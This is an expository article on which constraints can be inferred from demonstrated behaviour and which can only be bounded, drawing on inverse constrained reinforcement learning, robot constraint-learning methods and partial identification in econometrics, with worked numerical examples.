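# Which Human Constraints Can Be Identified from Observed Behaviour, and Which Only Bounded

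## What does it mean to identify a constraint from behaviour?

Identifying a constraint from behaviour means working out from a person's actions which limits they were acting under. Engineers face this problem when they want a robot or a driverless car to respect rules that nobody has written down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a motorway, where the right distance to the next car changes with speed, traffic and weather. Experienced drivers keep such a distance, but it is hard to write down as a formula, so researchers try to recover it from records of their driving. Economists have worked on similar questions for longer, because they infer people's tastes from their choices and often cannot see every option those people had.

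A driver takes the same long road to work every morning and never uses a shorter one. A sign may forbid through traffic on the shorter road, or a washed-out bridge may make it impassable. She may never have heard of it, or she may know it and be free to use it but dislike it. A log of her journeys looks the same in all four cases, and another year of identical journeys would not show which explanation is correct.

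The two explanations predict different behaviour once circumstances change. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a contested spot, while the next shortest avoids the spot and earns 9. The traveller always takes the detour, so an observer can conclude either that the spot is off limits or that passing through it carries a penalty of more than 1. If the penalty is 1.5 and in a new place the detour earns only 8, the short path earns 8.5 after the penalty. A traveller facing only the penalty would switch to the short path, while one under a ban would still take the detour.

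An avoided road also doesn't make a ban likely by itself, because people often pass up the quickest route. In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) tracked the cars of Minneapolis–St Paul residents by GPS and compared each trip with the quickest route between the same two points. About 34% of all trips followed that route exactly, compared with 13.5% of commutes, which tend to be longer and so offer more alternatives. In a similar comparison in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, about 28% of observed routes matched the quickest path in full. Nearly nine in ten of the Minneapolis–St Paul trips took less than five minutes longer than the quickest route, and Zhu and Levinson suggest that drivers made detours for reasons such as dropping off a child, stopping for coffee or liking some other feature of the road. They also mention limited knowledge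 of the network, which differs from the other reasons because a driver cannot choose a road she does not know about.

### Goals, limits and the standard model

A *constraint* is a limit on what a person may do, can do or considers doing. The sign, the broken bridge and the driver's ignorance of the road are all constraints. Economists treat such ignorance as a problem of unobserved choice sets. The driver's dislike of the road is not a constraint, because it is part of what she wants. The *demonstrator* is the person or agent whose behaviour the observer records. *Reward* describes the demonstrator's goal numerically, with higher numbers for outcomes the demonstrator likes better. Papers in control engineering often use a cost function instead, with the sign reversed.

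Researchers usually put goals and limits together in a *constrained Markov decision process*, a model of step-by-step choice. At each step t the demonstrator is in some state s, picks an action a, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The step brings a reward r(s, a) and also a cost c(s, a), where "cost" now means the quantity that a rule limits. The demonstrator follows a policy, meaning a probability for each action in each state, and chooses the policy that solves

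maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε.

Here E is an average over chance, γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count for less, and ε is the threshold, or budget, for the cost. A model can have several costs, each with its own threshold. For the driver, the states are junctions, the actions are turns, the reward falls with every minute of driving, and the cost is 1 whenever she enters the short road and 0 otherwise.

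The threshold ε determines whether the constraint is hard or soft. If costs are never negative and ε is zero, a single entry into the short road breaks the rule. This is a *hard constraint*, which the demonstrator may never break. If ε is above zero, the rule is a *soft constraint*, which limits an average or a total, so the driver may use the road on some mornings but not too often. Either kind is *binding* if removing it would change the behaviour and *slack* if it would not. For example, a ban on a road that the driver would never have wanted to use is slack.

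Planning works forwards from a reward and constraints to behaviour, while an observer has to work backwards from behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward from demonstrations. *Inverse constraint learning*, which most papers call inverse constrained reinforcement learning, infers the constraints. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the usual reward-learning problem has no constraints, while constraint learning takes the reward as given. The method in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) makes this strong assumption because many combinations of rewards and constraints could have generated the same trajectories. Even when the reward is known, different sets of constraints may explain the same demonstrations, as *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown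 constraints* (2026) notes.

### Ambiguity that more data would not cure

In econometrics, Lewbel (2018) frames identification in *The Identification Zoo* as roughly the question of whether we would know the quantity of interest if we knew the whole population that the data come from. The *identified set* contains every value of that quantity that fits both the assumptions and unlimited data. Any two values in it are observationally equivalent, meaning they would generate the same data. The quantity is *point identified* if the set contains a single value, and *partially identified* if it contains several values but excludes others. If the set excludes nothing, the behaviour is uninformative.

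A *sharp bound* is one that nobody could tighten without stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. More data of the same kind would not help, because the definition of identification already assumes an unlimited supply. *Recent Developments in Partial Identification* (Kline and Tamer, 2022) uses the term *outer identified set* for a set that certainly contains the truth but also contains some values that further reasoning from the same data and assumptions would rule out. Such a set is still valid, and researchers often settle for one because sharpness can be hard to prove. Economists normally use "the identified set" to mean the sharp one.

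Identification is a separate problem from the error that comes from having few observations. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, distinguishes identification, which concerns what would follow from a sample of unlimited size, from statistical inference, which concerns how chance variation affects conclusions from a limited one. An observer who has watched the driver for three days cannot be sure that she always avoids the short road. A year of watching removes that doubt but does not help the observer choose among the four explanations. Identification logically comes before inference, as Lewbel stresses, because if the population itself does not determine the unknown, no estimator can be relied on to approach the true value as the sample grows.

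Work on constraint learning has begun to make the same distinction. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) aim to recover a set of feasible constraints because a unique one is difficult to pin down. They first define that set for an observer who knows exactly what the demonstrator's policy is and how the environment works. They then examine how far a set computed from estimates of both can differ from the exact one.

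### Two actions and a cap

A small model makes these definitions concrete. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a world with one state and two actions, in which a rule limits action 2 to three quarters of all choices. They take the rule as known and ask what the behaviour reveals about the reward. We can use the same model to ask what the behaviour reveals about the rule, and work out the answers by hand.

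The person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(reward). This is a common model of imperfect choice, in which better actions are more frequent but worse ones still occur. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Write g for the reward of action 2 minus the reward of action 1. Without any rule, the share of choices that go to action 2 is

exp(r₂) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

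A gap of 0 gives one half, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88.

Now add a rule that the share of action 2 may not exceed some cap. In the language of constrained decision processes, action 2 has a cost of 1, action 1 has a cost of 0, and the cap is the threshold on the average cost, so this is a soft constraint. To see how the person responds, it helps to know where the exponential formula comes from. It describes someone who maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how evenly the choices spread over the actions. With a gap of 2, that sum climbs steadily as the share of action 2 rises to 0.88, and declines after that. A cap below 0.88 therefore stops the person on the way up, and the best they can do is to sit exactly at the cap. A cap above 0.88 makes no difference to them. In short,

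observed share = the smaller of the uncapped share and the cap.

Suppose the observer knows that the gap is 2 and sees a share of 0.75. Without a cap, the person would have gone to 0.88, so the cap is 0.75 and is point identified. If the observer sees 0.88 instead, the person is doing what they would do with no rule, and the cap could be anything from 0.88 to 1, where 1 amounts to no rule. The cap is then partially identified, and the bound is sharp because every cap in that range would produce the same share. No cap fits an observed share of 0.95, so the identified set would be empty, and the observer would have to give up an assumption, either the gap of 2 or the exponential model of choice.

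Someone who must obey the same rule without having seen it can use the set of possible caps to judge whether a plan is safe. After an observed share of 0.88, a plan to choose action 2 in 80% of choices is *guaranteed safe*, because every cap in the set allows it. A plan to choose it in 95% of choices is *undetermined*, because a cap of 0.97 would allow it and a cap of 0.90 would not. If the observed share had been 0.75, with the gap still known to be 2, both plans would be *guaranteed unsafe*, because the only cap in the set would forbid them. A reader who sees only a *point estimate*, a single cap returned when many fit, cannot tell an undetermined plan from a safe one.

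Sampling error is a separate problem. If the person picks action 2 in 15 of 20 choices, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.94. This includes 0.88, so the observer cannot yet tell whether any rule applies. If the person picks action 2 in 7,500 of 10,000 choices, the margin shrinks to about 0.01 either way, and the observer knows the cap just as precisely. If another person with the same gap picks action 2 in 8,808 of 10,000 choices, the observer again knows the share to within 0.01, but the cap could still be anywhere from 0.88 to 1, and a million more choices would not narrow that range.

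So far the observer has known the gap. If the gap is unknown, an observed share of 0.75 can arise in two ways, because the observed share is the smaller of the uncapped share and the cap. The uncapped share may be 0.75, which requires exp(g) = 3, a gap of ln 3 or about 1.10. The cap can then be anything from 0.75 up. Or the cap may be 0.75, in which case the gap can be anything from ln 3 up.

With the gap on the horizontal axis and the cap on the vertical axis, these solutions form an L with its corner at a gap of 1.10 and a cap of 0.75. One arm rises vertically from the corner to a cap of 1. On this arm, the person wants action 2 only three quarters of the time, and the rule, if there is one, is slack. The other arm extends right without end. On that arm, the person would like action 2 more often, perhaps far more often, but the rule limits them to 0.75. Every point off the L conflicts with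 the data. For example, a gap of 2 with a cap of 0.9, which lies between the arms, would give a share of 0.88, and a gap of 1 would give at most 0.73 under any cap.

Reported separately, the two unknowns are a cap between 0.75 and 1 and a gap of at least 1.10. Each interval is sharp on its own, but together they give only an outer set for the pair, a rectangular region that the data almost entirely exclude. The interval for the cap requires only the observed share and the assumption that the person obeys the rule, not a model of choice. The exponential model ties the cap to the gap, so it can narrow the interval for the cap only if the observer knows something about the gap.

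The two arms also correspond to different people. Someone with a gap of 2 under a cap of 0.75 behaves the same as someone with a gap of 1.10 and no cap, so the cap has the same effect as a penalty of 0.90 on action 2. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general theorem of which this is a small case. If the rule is abolished, the person with a gap of 2 moves to 0.88 and the other stays at 0.75, much as the two travellers behaved differently once the detour became worse.

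Behaviour reveals a constraint only where the person had a reason to cross it. If someone likes to drive at 40, their speed doesn't show whether the limit is 50 or 70. Yue and colleagues prove a version of this for constrained decision processes. If the demonstrator passes up an action that would have brought more reward than their own behaviour, then their expected cost must equal the threshold. The argument requires the observer to know the reward, and choices alone give only limited information about it. Manski points out that a choice reveals preference only among *feasible* actions, by showing that the person likes the chosen one at least as well as the others. If the short road is not feasible, a driver's choice of the long one doesn't show which she would prefer.

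When a person has little reason to violate a constraint, whether an observer can identify it depends a good deal on the model of choice. If a person values an action at 5 less than the alternative, the exponential model predicts that they would still choose it about 0.7% of the time when it is permitted, so in unlimited data a ban would show up as a share of exactly zero. This relies on the assumption, described by Liu and colleagues, that the demonstrator gives every permitted action some positive probability. In a finite sample the ban is harder to detect, because even if the action were permitted, the observer would need to watch about 450 choices before the chance of never seeing it fell to one in twenty. If the person is a perfect optimiser, who never picks the worse of two actions, no amount of data can reveal a ban on the worse one.

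### Where the practice of reporting sets comes from

The practice of reporting a set when the evidence doesn't support a single value comes from econometrics, and chiefly from Charles Manski. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, traces the idea back to Ragnar Frisch, who bounded the slope of a regression in 1934, and to Marschak and Andrews, who bounded production functions in 1944, but adds that economists largely ignored such results until the late 1980s. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, blamed this partly on a "historical fixation of econometrics on point identification" and calculated a bound from a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. The investigators had interviewed 106 men and, six months later, could find only 64 of them, of whom 21 now had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had found one, the rate of exit from homelessness was 21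 in 106, or 0.20; if all of them had, it was 63 in 106, or 0.59. The bound requires no assumption about why the men went missing. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes the research programme that grew from this work as a shift of focus from points to sets. The researcher begins with what the data alone imply, then adds assumptions and reports how much each one narrows the answer. Stronger assumptions make the conclusions less believable, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. In the two-action example, moving from "the cap is somewhere between 0.75 and 1" to "the cap is 0.75" takes one added assumption about the person's goal, that the gap is 2, and if the gap is really 1.10, the observer may have inferred a cap that does not exist.

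## What can be inferred when the person's goal is known?

An observer who knows what the demonstrator wants can sometimes narrow a range of possible constraints to a single one. In the two-action model, an observer who knew the gap could infer the cap exactly from the behaviour whenever the cap was binding. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, apply the same idea to robots and vehicles that must avoid forbidden places. Suppose a demonstrator takes the best path from a start to a goal that the rules allow, where "best" may mean shortest, fastest or least effortful. If the observer finds a better path between the same two points that the vehicle could physically follow, that path must break a rule the observer does not yet know. Otherwise, the demonstrator's path would not have been the best one allowed.

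The argument works only if the observer knows the cost and every other limit on the vehicle, such as how sharply it can turn. A lower-cost path is not evidence of a rule if it needs a tighter turn than the car can make. The unknown rule must also be a hard constraint that stays the same from one journey to the next. In the simplest version, the rule applies to single points, so a path breaks it if any of its points lies in the forbidden region. For the driver who never takes the short road, these conditions amount to assuming that she cares only about time, knows the road and could physically use it. These assumptions rule out dislike, ignorance and the washed-out bridge, leaving a ban as the only explanation.

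A record of careful driving contains only permitted behaviour. If the observer knows the driver's goal, however, they can treat better paths that the driver did not take as examples of violations, without needing to see a crash. Roboticists still use this inference. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for directing robots through language, simulates random inputs, keeps those that would have served the goal better than the demonstration, and treats them as violations.

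### From forgone paths to a map

Chou and colleagues divide the space into a grid and search for maps that mark each cell as forbidden (1) or allowed (0). A computer first collects forgone paths, which are feasible paths that would have served the person's goal better than the demonstrated one. On a small grid it can list them all. A robot that moves continuously has infinitely many, so the computer samples them with a procedure called hit-and-run. Starting from the demonstrated path, it repeatedly picks a random direction in which to deform the path and moves a random distance in that direction without leaving the set of forgone paths. After enough repetitions, the samples spread evenly over the whole set.

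The computer then searches for a map that satisfies two conditions, where O(z) is the mark on cell z:

Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each forgone path

Every cell that a demonstrator visited is allowed, and every path that was better for the goal but not taken contains at least one forbidden cell. Usually many maps of allowed and forbidden cells fit these conditions. If the data included every possible journey and every better path, these maps would make up the identified set. With less data they form an outer set, which still contains the true map as long as the grid lines up with the edge of the forbidden region. If it does, anything all the maps agree on must be true.

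Listing all the maps to check for agreement is rarely practical, because a grid of G cells has 2^G maps. Instead, for each unvisited cell, the computer assumes the cell is allowed and searches for a map that still fits. If it finds none, every consistent map forbids the cell, so it is guaranteed unsafe.

The two conditions determine which cells are guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe or undetermined. Only the visited cells are guaranteed safe, because a map that forbids all the others always fits the data. Such a map allows every demonstration and puts a forbidden cell on every forgone path. An unvisited cell is guaranteed unsafe exactly when it is the only unvisited cell on some forgone path. If there is no such path, a map can allow the cell, forbid all the other unvisited ones and still fit the data, so the cell is undetermined. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019) similarly conclude in *Learning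 Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* that, on a grid, learning that a cell is safe can show that another is unsafe, but learning that a cell is unsafe never determines whether another is safe.

Suppose someone who wants the shortest route crosses a room of three squares by three, from the middle of the left side to the middle of the right side, and can step diagonally. The straight route has length 2, but the person goes through the top middle square, a route of two diagonal steps with length 2.83. The straight route is the only shorter one, and the centre is the only square on it that the person didn't visit. The centre is therefore guaranteed unsafe, the three visited squares are guaranteed safe, and the other five are undetermined.

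In a room four squares long, the straight route has length 3, but the person takes a diagonal step up, one step along and a diagonal step down, for a length of 3.83. Again only the straight route is shorter, but it now contains two unvisited inner squares. At least one of them must be forbidden, and this journey does not show which. A different journey could show that a particular one is forbidden. If someone going from the square above it to the square below it walks round by the starting square, which earlier walkers have shown to be safe, then only the square they avoided can explain the detour.

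Long paths that the person did not take are therefore weak evidence. A path of T cells whose ends are safe excludes only the maps that allow all T − 2 cells between them, which is 1/2^(T−2) of all maps. That is half of all maps for a three-cell path and one in 256 for a ten-cell path. Chou and colleagues get more from each demonstration by holding most of it fixed and varying a short stretch. This works when costs add up along the path, because a stretch with a lower cost then lowers the cost of the whole path.

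### Twenty-five cells and three remaining maps

Chou and colleagues show how much demonstrations can narrow the possibilities on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. The demonstrators take the shortest permitted route between various starts and goals. Before any demonstration, there are 2^25 possible maps, or about 33.6 million. The count then falls as follows.

| Demonstrations | Maps that fit the visited cells | Maps that also fit the forgone paths |
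|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The middle column contains only powers of two, because each newly visited cell halves the number of maps. Four demonstrations cover 17 cells and leave 8 unvisited, so 2^8 = 256 maps remain. The forgone paths reduce the count by a further factor of about 22 after one demonstration and about 85 after two. The factor then stays the same because the third and fourth demonstrations each add two safe cells, but their forgone paths rule out no additional maps.

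The three maps that remain all forbid the same six cells. Of two further cells, one map forbids the first, another forbids the second, and the third, which is the true map, forbids both. Better sampling would not help, because the computer listed every shorter path in this example. More demonstrations would not help either. To tell whether a particular one of the two cells is forbidden, an observer would need a journey on which some route shorter than the demonstrated one passes through that cell and not the other. Chou and colleagues report that no choice of start and goal provides such a journey, as long as the demonstrators minimise distance.

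A cell-by-cell report omits part of what the observer knows. Each of the two cells is undetermined, but a route through both is guaranteed to be unsafe because each of the three maps forbids at least one of them. Similarly, separate intervals for the cap and the gap gave only an outer set for the pair. To use everything in the data, a planner has to check whole routes against the consistent maps, not just look up each cell's label.

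### Only the edge of a forbidden region

So when the cost is path length, some cells stay undetermined however many people are observed. Chou and colleagues prove a more general limit that holds for any cost. If the vehicle can move at most Δx in one time step, an observer can learn that a point is guaranteed unsafe only when the point is inside the forbidden region and within Δx of its edge.

To identify a particular point on a forgone path as forbidden, the observer must already know that every other point on the path is safe, including the points just before and after it. The vehicle moves at most Δx per step, so the identified point lies within Δx of a safe point, and the edge of the forbidden region is somewhere between the two. The observer cannot identify a forbidden point more than Δx from the edge in this way, because its neighbours on any forgone path are also forbidden and so can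 never be known to be safe.

If a forbidden square measures 10 metres by 10 and the vehicle moves at most 1 metre per step, the shell covers 36 of the square's 100 square metres. With steps of at most 10 centimetres, it covers about 4. If the vehicle moves in continuous time, the shell is only the square's edge.

Observed behaviour does not determine whether the interior of a forbidden region is also forbidden. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) shows that every forbidden path with safe endpoints has at least one point in the region's outer shell, since the vehicle cannot cross the shell in a single step. A map that forbids the shell but allows the interior therefore fits every demonstration and every forgone path. Whether the interior is forbidden hardly matters for a vehicle with the same step length that starts outside,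 because it cannot get there without entering the shell. It would matter for a faster vehicle that could cross the shell in one step, or for a drone that could land in the middle.

The observer often learns less than the theorem's upper limit. When the person minimises path length, a straight stretch of a demonstration has no shorter alternative, so it produces no forgone paths. Long straight walls are also hard to learn, because a straight line between two points on the same side of a wall never touches it. A shortcut has to cut a corner or go through the wall. In a larger U-shaped example, Chou and colleagues find that the guaranteed unsafe cells leave out the parts of the region near its long straight edges. Restrictive dynamics also limit what can be learned, because a vehicle with only one possible way to get from its start to its goal has no alternative to forgo. What the observer learns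 therefore depends heavily on where the journeys begin and end, and *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) selects starts and goals to make demonstrations run tight against the unknown constraint.

### What a known shape adds

The grid method treats each cell as separate from its neighbours, although real forbidden regions are often solid objects with simple outlines. An observer who knows the kind of shape can infer more. Chou and colleagues describe the region by a few unknown numbers θ, such as the positions of the sides of a box. As before, the region must avoid every demonstration and contain at least one point of every forgone path. A point is known to be forbidden if it lies inside the region for every θ that meets these conditions, and known to be safe if it lies outside for every such θ. Otherwise its status is undetermined.

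Suppose a rule forbids a robot's hand from being at certain heights, and the observer knows that these heights form a single interval. Demonstrations on different tasks show that 20 and 80 centimetres are safe, and forgone paths show that 40 and 60 centimetres are not. Every height from 40 to 60 is then guaranteed unsafe, including heights that appear on no path. Every height below 20 or above 80 is guaranteed safe, because an unsafe interval that reached that far would include 20 or 80. Only heights between 20 and 40 and between 60 and 80 remain undetermined. Without the assumption of a single interval, the observer would know the status of only those four heights.

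Knowing the shape of an unsafe region also lets us infer its interior. If the region is a solid box and points on opposite sides of it are unsafe, then so is everything between them. When Chou and colleagues repeated the larger U-shaped experiment assuming that the region consisted of three boxes, they recovered it exactly from six of the original eleven demonstrations. Knowing the shape also makes large problems manageable, because a six-dimensional box has only twelve unknown numbers, while a grid with ten cells along each of six dimensions has a million cells. Chou and colleagues recovered almost all of such a box for the position and tilt of a robot's hand from seven demonstrations.

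The observer can also add structure by describing places in terms of their features instead of their coordinates. In one test by Chou and colleagues, a wheeled robot slips wherever the gradient of the ground reaches 0.05. The learner classified places by gradient and recovered this threshold exactly from a single safe path. This approach assumes that two places with the same gradient are equally safe, an assumption that a grid of coordinates does not require.

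These inferences depend on assuming the right shape for the region. Chou and colleagues study a region made up of an unknown number of boxes. If the learner allows for more boxes than there are, its guarantees still hold, but it may make fewer of them. If it allows for too few, it may guarantee that a safe place is unsafe, or the reverse. Their learner starts with one box and adds another only when no arrangement fits the data. In the U-shaped example, it was using two boxes after the second demonstration and labelled some permitted ground unsafe. The error disappeared when it moved to three boxes.

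The observer can never tell from the data alone whether the learner has allowed for enough boxes, because part of the unsafe region may lie where no demonstration came near. The number of boxes has to come from outside knowledge, so the observer faces Manski's trade-off between strong conclusions and believable assumptions. The safest course is to allow for more boxes than seem necessary, though this leaves more of the map undetermined. Chou and colleagues also suggest sampling many regions that fit the data to estimate how likely an undetermined point is to be unsafe.

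Chou and colleagues also fitted a penalty, instead of a constraint, to two demonstrations that went round a square obstacle. As with the two travellers, the difference between the penalty and the constraint showed only in new circumstances. From other starting points, the optimal path under the penalty ran straight through the obstacle, while the method that learned a constraint recovered the square exactly and produced paths that went round it.

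### Optimality conditions in place of forgone paths

So far the demonstrator has had to choose the best of all permitted paths, which is called the *globally optimal* path. People often find a reasonable path and improve it until no small change makes it better, without checking whether a completely different path would be better still. Such a path is *locally optimal*. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) infer constraints from locally optimal behaviour without sampling any forgone paths.

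They use the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions, which a locally optimal solution of a constrained problem normally has to satisfy. A stretched rubber band gives the idea. Left alone, it runs straight between its two ends. If it bends at some point, something must be pressing on it there. The conditions assign each constraint a number λ, called a *multiplier*, that measures how hard the constraint presses. For a constraint of the form g(x) ≤ 0, they are:

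∇cost(x) + λ ∇g(x) = 0,  λ ≥ 0,  g(x) ≤ 0,  λ g(x) = 0.

The equation with the gradients (∇) is called *stationarity*. It means that the gradient of the cost and the gradient of the constraint, weighted by the multiplier λ, cancel exactly. The condition λ g(x) = 0 is called *complementary slackness*. It means that either the multiplier is zero or the constraint holds with equality, so a constraint can contribute to the stationarity equation only when the demonstrator is at its boundary.

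Suppose a driver wants to travel at 60 and chooses a speed x to minimise (x − 60)², subject to an unknown limit x ≤ b. If the observer sees a speed of 50, stationarity gives 2(50 − 60) + λ = 0, so λ is 20. Because λ is positive, complementary slackness implies that the driver is at the limit, so b is 50. If the observer sees a speed of 60 instead, λ is 0 and the limit could be anything from 60 up. As with the cap on action 2, the observer can identify the limit only when it changes the driver's behaviour. The multiplier also measures how much the driver would gain from a looser limit. Near 50, raising the limit by one unit lowers (x − 60)² by about 20.

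A real path has many points, and the known constraints have multipliers too, so a path can have more than one explanation. If it bends where a known wall could account for the bend, the unknown constraint may not be affecting it there. A computer therefore searches for the constraint and all the multipliers together, requiring the conditions to hold for every demonstration. To classify a particular point, it searches once with the added requirement that the point is unsafe and once with the requirement that it is safe. The point is guaranteed safe if the first search fails, guaranteed unsafe if the second fails, and undetermined if both succeed. As on the grid, this guarantee depends on the learner having the right family of shapes. The true constraint is then always among those that satisfy the conditions, so anything they all agree on is true of it too.

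Local optimality is a weaker assumption than global optimality, so more constraints fit the same demonstrations. Chou and colleagues give an example with a box-shaped obstacle and two demonstrations that bend round it. If both are globally optimal, every shorter path must hit the obstacle, and together these paths mark a sizeable part of the box as unsafe. If both are only locally optimal, the obstacle could be a horizontal line with no area that touches the middle point of each path, since this would block any small improvement. The observer then learns of no area that is guaranteed safe or unsafe. With another arrangement of demonstrations, the observer recovers the whole box under either assumption.

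Chou and colleagues prove that assuming local optimality can never reveal more forbidden points than assuming global optimality, provided that the global method can use every forgone path. In practice a computer samples only some of those paths, and the local method can then reveal more. In one test, a robot arm served drinks under 15 unknown limits covering the bar and its cabinet, the tilt of the hand and the space around the customer. From five imperfect human demonstrations, the method based on local optimality conditions recovered the safe and unsafe sets in full, while the earlier method, based on sampled paths, failed to learn that the bar top and the cabinet were off limits.

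Assuming only local optimality is also safer when the demonstrator's route is only locally optimal. If a demonstrator took a good route round the left of an obstacle and never considered a shorter one on the right, an observer who assumes global optimality will wrongly conclude that something blocks the right-hand side. The same mistake would lead the observer to conclude that the driver who doesn't know about the short road is forbidden to use it.

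The method of optimality conditions needs the equations of motion, while the sampling method needs only a simulator. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removes this requirement by learning the motion from the demonstrations and adding simulated improvements to them.

Chou and colleagues also let the goal be partly unknown, and find that the kind of uncertainty matters more than the amount. In one test, the demonstrator was known to dislike distance, but 20 parameters describing how much were unknown. The learner still recovered the obstacle exactly. In another test, only two parameters were unknown, but they could be negative, so the demonstrator might have been trying to make the path as long as possible. That goal would explain the detours without an obstacle, so the learner could guarantee nothing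 about any point.

### A demonstrator who is slightly worse than optimal

Even a person with a perfectly clear goal rarely finds the exact optimum. Among the drivers of Minneapolis–St Paul, an observer who took every faster alternative to be off limits would invent a great many bans. Chou and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the demonstrator's cost is at most a fraction δ above the lowest permitted cost. If the demonstration costs C and the best permitted path costs C*, then

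C ≤ (1 + δ) C*,  so  C* ≥ C / (1 + δ).

A forgone path with a cost below C/(1 + δ) has a lower cost than the best permitted path, so it must break the unknown rule. A forgone path with a cost between C/(1 + δ) and C may be forbidden, or it may be permitted and the demonstrator missed it, so the observer has to set it aside. For example, if a driver takes 22 minutes and δ is 0.1, only forgone routes that would take less than 20 minutes are informative.

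The observer can therefore infer from a detour that some square is forbidden only if the detour is long compared with the allowance for error, δ. In the room of three squares by four, the person walked 3.83 when the straight route measured 3, about 28% further. With δ at 0.1, the observer can conclude that at least one of the two inner squares is forbidden. With δ at 0.3, the cut-off falls to 2.94, below the length of the straight route, and the observer learns only which squares are safe.

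Chou and colleagues tried a compromise on people steering a simulated car round a box and between trees. If a person's path had cost c, they treated paths costing less than 0.9c as certainly unsafe. Between 0.9c and c, the probability that a path was unsafe fell linearly from 1 to 0, so a path costing 0.95c had a probability of one half. This method uses paths that the strict rule would discard, but it produces a map of probabilities with no guarantee. The average error was the highest of all their experiments, which they attributed to mislabelled paths.

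To accommodate imperfect behaviour, the computer can also look for the constraint that comes closest to satisfying the optimality conditions of stationarity and complementary slackness, rather than requiring them to hold exactly. Chou and colleagues warn that the results are then difficult to guarantee, because nobody knows in general how a given degree of suboptimality translates into a violation of the conditions. In their experiments, the learned regions still tended to be conservative.

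The observer also needs a value for δ, which cannot be inferred from a single detour. A route 10% longer than the shortest could come from a careless driver who faces no ban or from a perfect driver who obeys one. An observer who sets δ too high will miss real constraints, while one who sets it too low will mark permitted places as guaranteed unsafe. Chou and colleagues had this problem when people moved a robot arm in virtual reality. They did not know exactly how far from optimal the movements were, so their method at first overestimated the forbidden range for one of the angles. The error shrank only when a fifth demonstration passed through part of that range.

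## Why do learning methods return one constraint when many fit?

The margin δ allows for people who fall short of the best route. Another way to do this is to give every permitted route a probability, with better routes more likely, and then look for the constraint that makes the observed journeys most probable. These methods usually return a single constraint and no list of undetermined places, although many constraints still fit. Liu and colleagues draw three different forbidden regions that explain the same demonstrated paths equally well. A method that returns only one of them needs a rule for choosing, which the method's designer supplies.

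### Why any unvisited place can look forbidden

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts from a model of the task that leaves out the unknown constraints. A general car model might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the law may limit speed to 100 km/h, and a particular engine may not manage more than 4 m/s². The method searches for both kinds of limit in the same way. It can find a forbidden place, a forbidden action or a forbidden feature shared by several places.

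In a world without chance events, the probability of a trajectory ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ obeys the constraints C, and 0 otherwise.

R(ξ) is the total reward of trajectory ξ. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that obey C, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Scobee and Sastry assume that all constraints are equally likely beforehand, so the most probable constraint is the one under which the demonstrations are most probable.

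The rewards of the demonstrated trajectories are the same whatever C is. A constraint can therefore make them more probable only by shrinking Z, which means forbidding other trajectories. Suppose that a share q of all journeys would enter some region under the current model, and that none of N demonstrations does. A ban on the region removes that share, and the probability of every remaining trajectory rises from p to p/(1 − q). The logarithm of the probability of all N demonstrations then rises by

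−N ln(1 − q).

This is positive whenever q is above zero. Banning a region therefore improves the fit whenever someone might have entered it but nobody did, even if the region is safe.

The gain is minus the logarithm of (1 − q)^N, the chance that N independent journeys would all miss the region if people were free to enter it.

| Share of journeys that would enter the region | Demonstrations | Gain from a ban | Chance of missing the region if it is allowed |
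|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 20% | 20 | 4.46 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 100 | 5.13 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 100 | 22.3 | about 2 in 10 billion |

With 20 demonstrations, a gain of 1.03 is very weak evidence, because 20 journeys by people who were free to enter the region would all miss it more than a third of the time. A map also contains many such regions. If 100 allowed cells each attract 5% of journeys, we should expect 20 journeys to miss about 36 of them, and a ban on any of those 36 would improve the fit. Scobee and Sastry point out that if every combination of bans is a candidate, the best-fitting one always forbids everything the demonstrators did not do.

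Under the exponential model, enough data solves this problem, because someone eventually visits every allowed place that a journey can reach. If people always take the best route, no amount of data solves it (see the first section).

### A greedy search and when it stops

With limited data, something other than the likelihood has to limit the number of bans. Scobee and Sastry consider choosing from a library of plausible constraints, or subtracting a penalty for the size of the constraint. A size penalty would require a search through every combination of bans, which quickly becomes too large, so they add bans one at a time:

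1. Start with no unknown constraints, and calculate what share of journeys would touch each place, action or feature at least once.
2. Set aside every candidate that appears in a demonstration.
3. Ban the remaining candidate with the largest share.
4. Recalculate the shares, because the journeys that are still allowed have become more probable, and repeat.
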